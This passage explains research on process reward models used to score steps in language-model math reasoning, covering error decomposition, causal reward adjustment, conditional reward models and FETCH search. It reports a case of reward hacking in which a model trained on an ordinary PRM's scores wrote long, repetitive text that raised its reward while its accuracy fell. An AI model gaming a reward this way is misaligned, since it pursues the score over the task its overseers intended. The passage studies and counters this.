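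Another shared error arises when one language model supplied the labels and a different one does the search. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides a PRM's error into two parts:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the chance that the labelling model succeeds from this point, and q₂ is the same chance for the searching model. If the labelling model succeeds from step C in the garden example 30 percent of the time and the searching model succeeds 90 percent of the time, a score of 0.35 is only 0.05 too high for the labelling model but 0.55 too low for the searching model. Scoring the step more times can't correct the second part of the error, since even a scorer that predicted the labelling model's success perfectly would give 0.30. In the paper's experiments, overestimation was worse on problems unlike the training data.

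### Removing features unrelated to correctness

A shared error may be correctable if its cause is known. *Causal Reward Adjustment* attributes some errors to features such as step length or stock phrases, which can correlate with high labels in the training data without making a step correct. In its example, a PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step containing the condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies.

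The method first trains sparse autoencoders, networks that break down the PRM's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. It then compares steps that are wrong but score highly with all other steps, and selects the features whose activity differs most between the two groups. To adjust a step's score, the program sets each selected feature to a range of values, reruns the rest of the PRM, and averages the results according to how common each value is:

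adjusted score = Σ (score with the feature at z) × (share of steps with the feature at z)

For example, suppose 40 percent of steps contain a certain phrase, and a step would score 0.95 with it and 0.55 without it. The adjusted score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.71, whether or not the step contains the phrase.

Across six pairings of a language model with a PRM, the adjustment raised the average accuracy of beam search from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on MATH and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on GSM8K. It lowered the inflated scores of wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average. That reduction would leave the step in the example at about 0.93, so the method mainly helps when a correct step scores only slightly lower than the wrong one.

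Selecting features requires labelled examples of hacking, and can only find features that are common in them. It may also remove useful information, because the comparison group includes steps with low scores. A feature that raises scores for good reasons could therefore also differ between the groups.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed what the scorer learns. Their conditional reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first from which the path can no longer reach the right answer. The score of a path after t steps is the probability that this has not happened yet:

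S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A path whose three steps have h values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 scores 0.84. Scores mean the same thing for every path, so a search can compare partial paths that share no steps.

In beam searches with 100 samples on MATH, the method reached 63.0 percent accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 64.1 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. The best of four other scorers reached 58.8 and 61.1 percent. With a third model, Llama 3.1, the method reached 41.0 percent, slightly behind the best other scorer at 41.3. When choosing among 128 samples from a 3-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct answer for 56.6 percent of problems, less than a point ahead of the next-best scorer, although the samples included a correct answer for 90.2 percent.

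The difference was larger in reinforcement learning. When training rewarded the scores of an ordinary PRM, the model's text became long and repetitive, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the conditional model, accuracy on MATH reached 77.8 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for the ordinary PRM and 76.2 percent for training on known answers. Part of the reason may be that the conditional model's reward for each step, log(1 − h(t)), is never positive, so repetition can't add to the total. This can also favour short paths, as it did in translation.

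The repair depends on labels that mark where wrong paths first fail, which Zhang and colleagues took from the Math-Shepherd data. Without these labels, best-of-N accuracy on MATH fell from 47.0 percent at N = 8 to 38.2 percent at N = 128. With a tenth of them, accuracy at N = 128 rose to 47.6 percent. False positives such as path B remain however many labels are used, because training counts every step as correct when the final answer is right.

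### Merging equivalent steps and steadying scores

In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) address random differences between scores. They found that searches waste effort on equivalent steps, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". They also found that a grader can give very different scores to correct solutions, which makes a search jump between branches without finishing them.

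FETCH groups new steps with similar meanings and treats each group as one node. It also steadies the scores in two ways. In training, the target for a step combines the final results of rollouts with the grader's scores for later steps, which vary less than those results. During the search, FETCH averages the scores of two graders. For MATH, it uses only the averaging, because the training labels for that dataset already came from many rollouts.

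| Search | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| with merging | 83.6% | 880 | 38.0% | 2,890 |
| with steadier scores | 84.7% | 2,250 | 38.8% | 7,630 |
| with both | 85.2% | 870 | 38.4% | 3,040 |
| MCTS | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |
| with both | 85.3% | 2,600 | 40.0% | 22,900 |

Merging mostly saves computation, and steadier scores account for most of the accuracy gain on GSM8K. On MATH, the gain for best-first search is one problem out of 500.

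Merging doesn't remove upward errors, because each group takes the highest score among its members. This worked better than taking the average or the lowest. If three wordings of a faulty step score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the group scores 0.9, so the search still follows the most overrated wording. Averaging two graders' scores reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors both learned from similar labels.

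The equivalence test can even treat an unsound step as equivalent to a sound one. To train the model that measures similarity, Wang and colleagues label two partial paths as equivalent if swapping them barely changes the probability of what the language model writes next. In the garden example, A and B both continue with 16 × 3 = 48, so the test could group them even though only one is sound.
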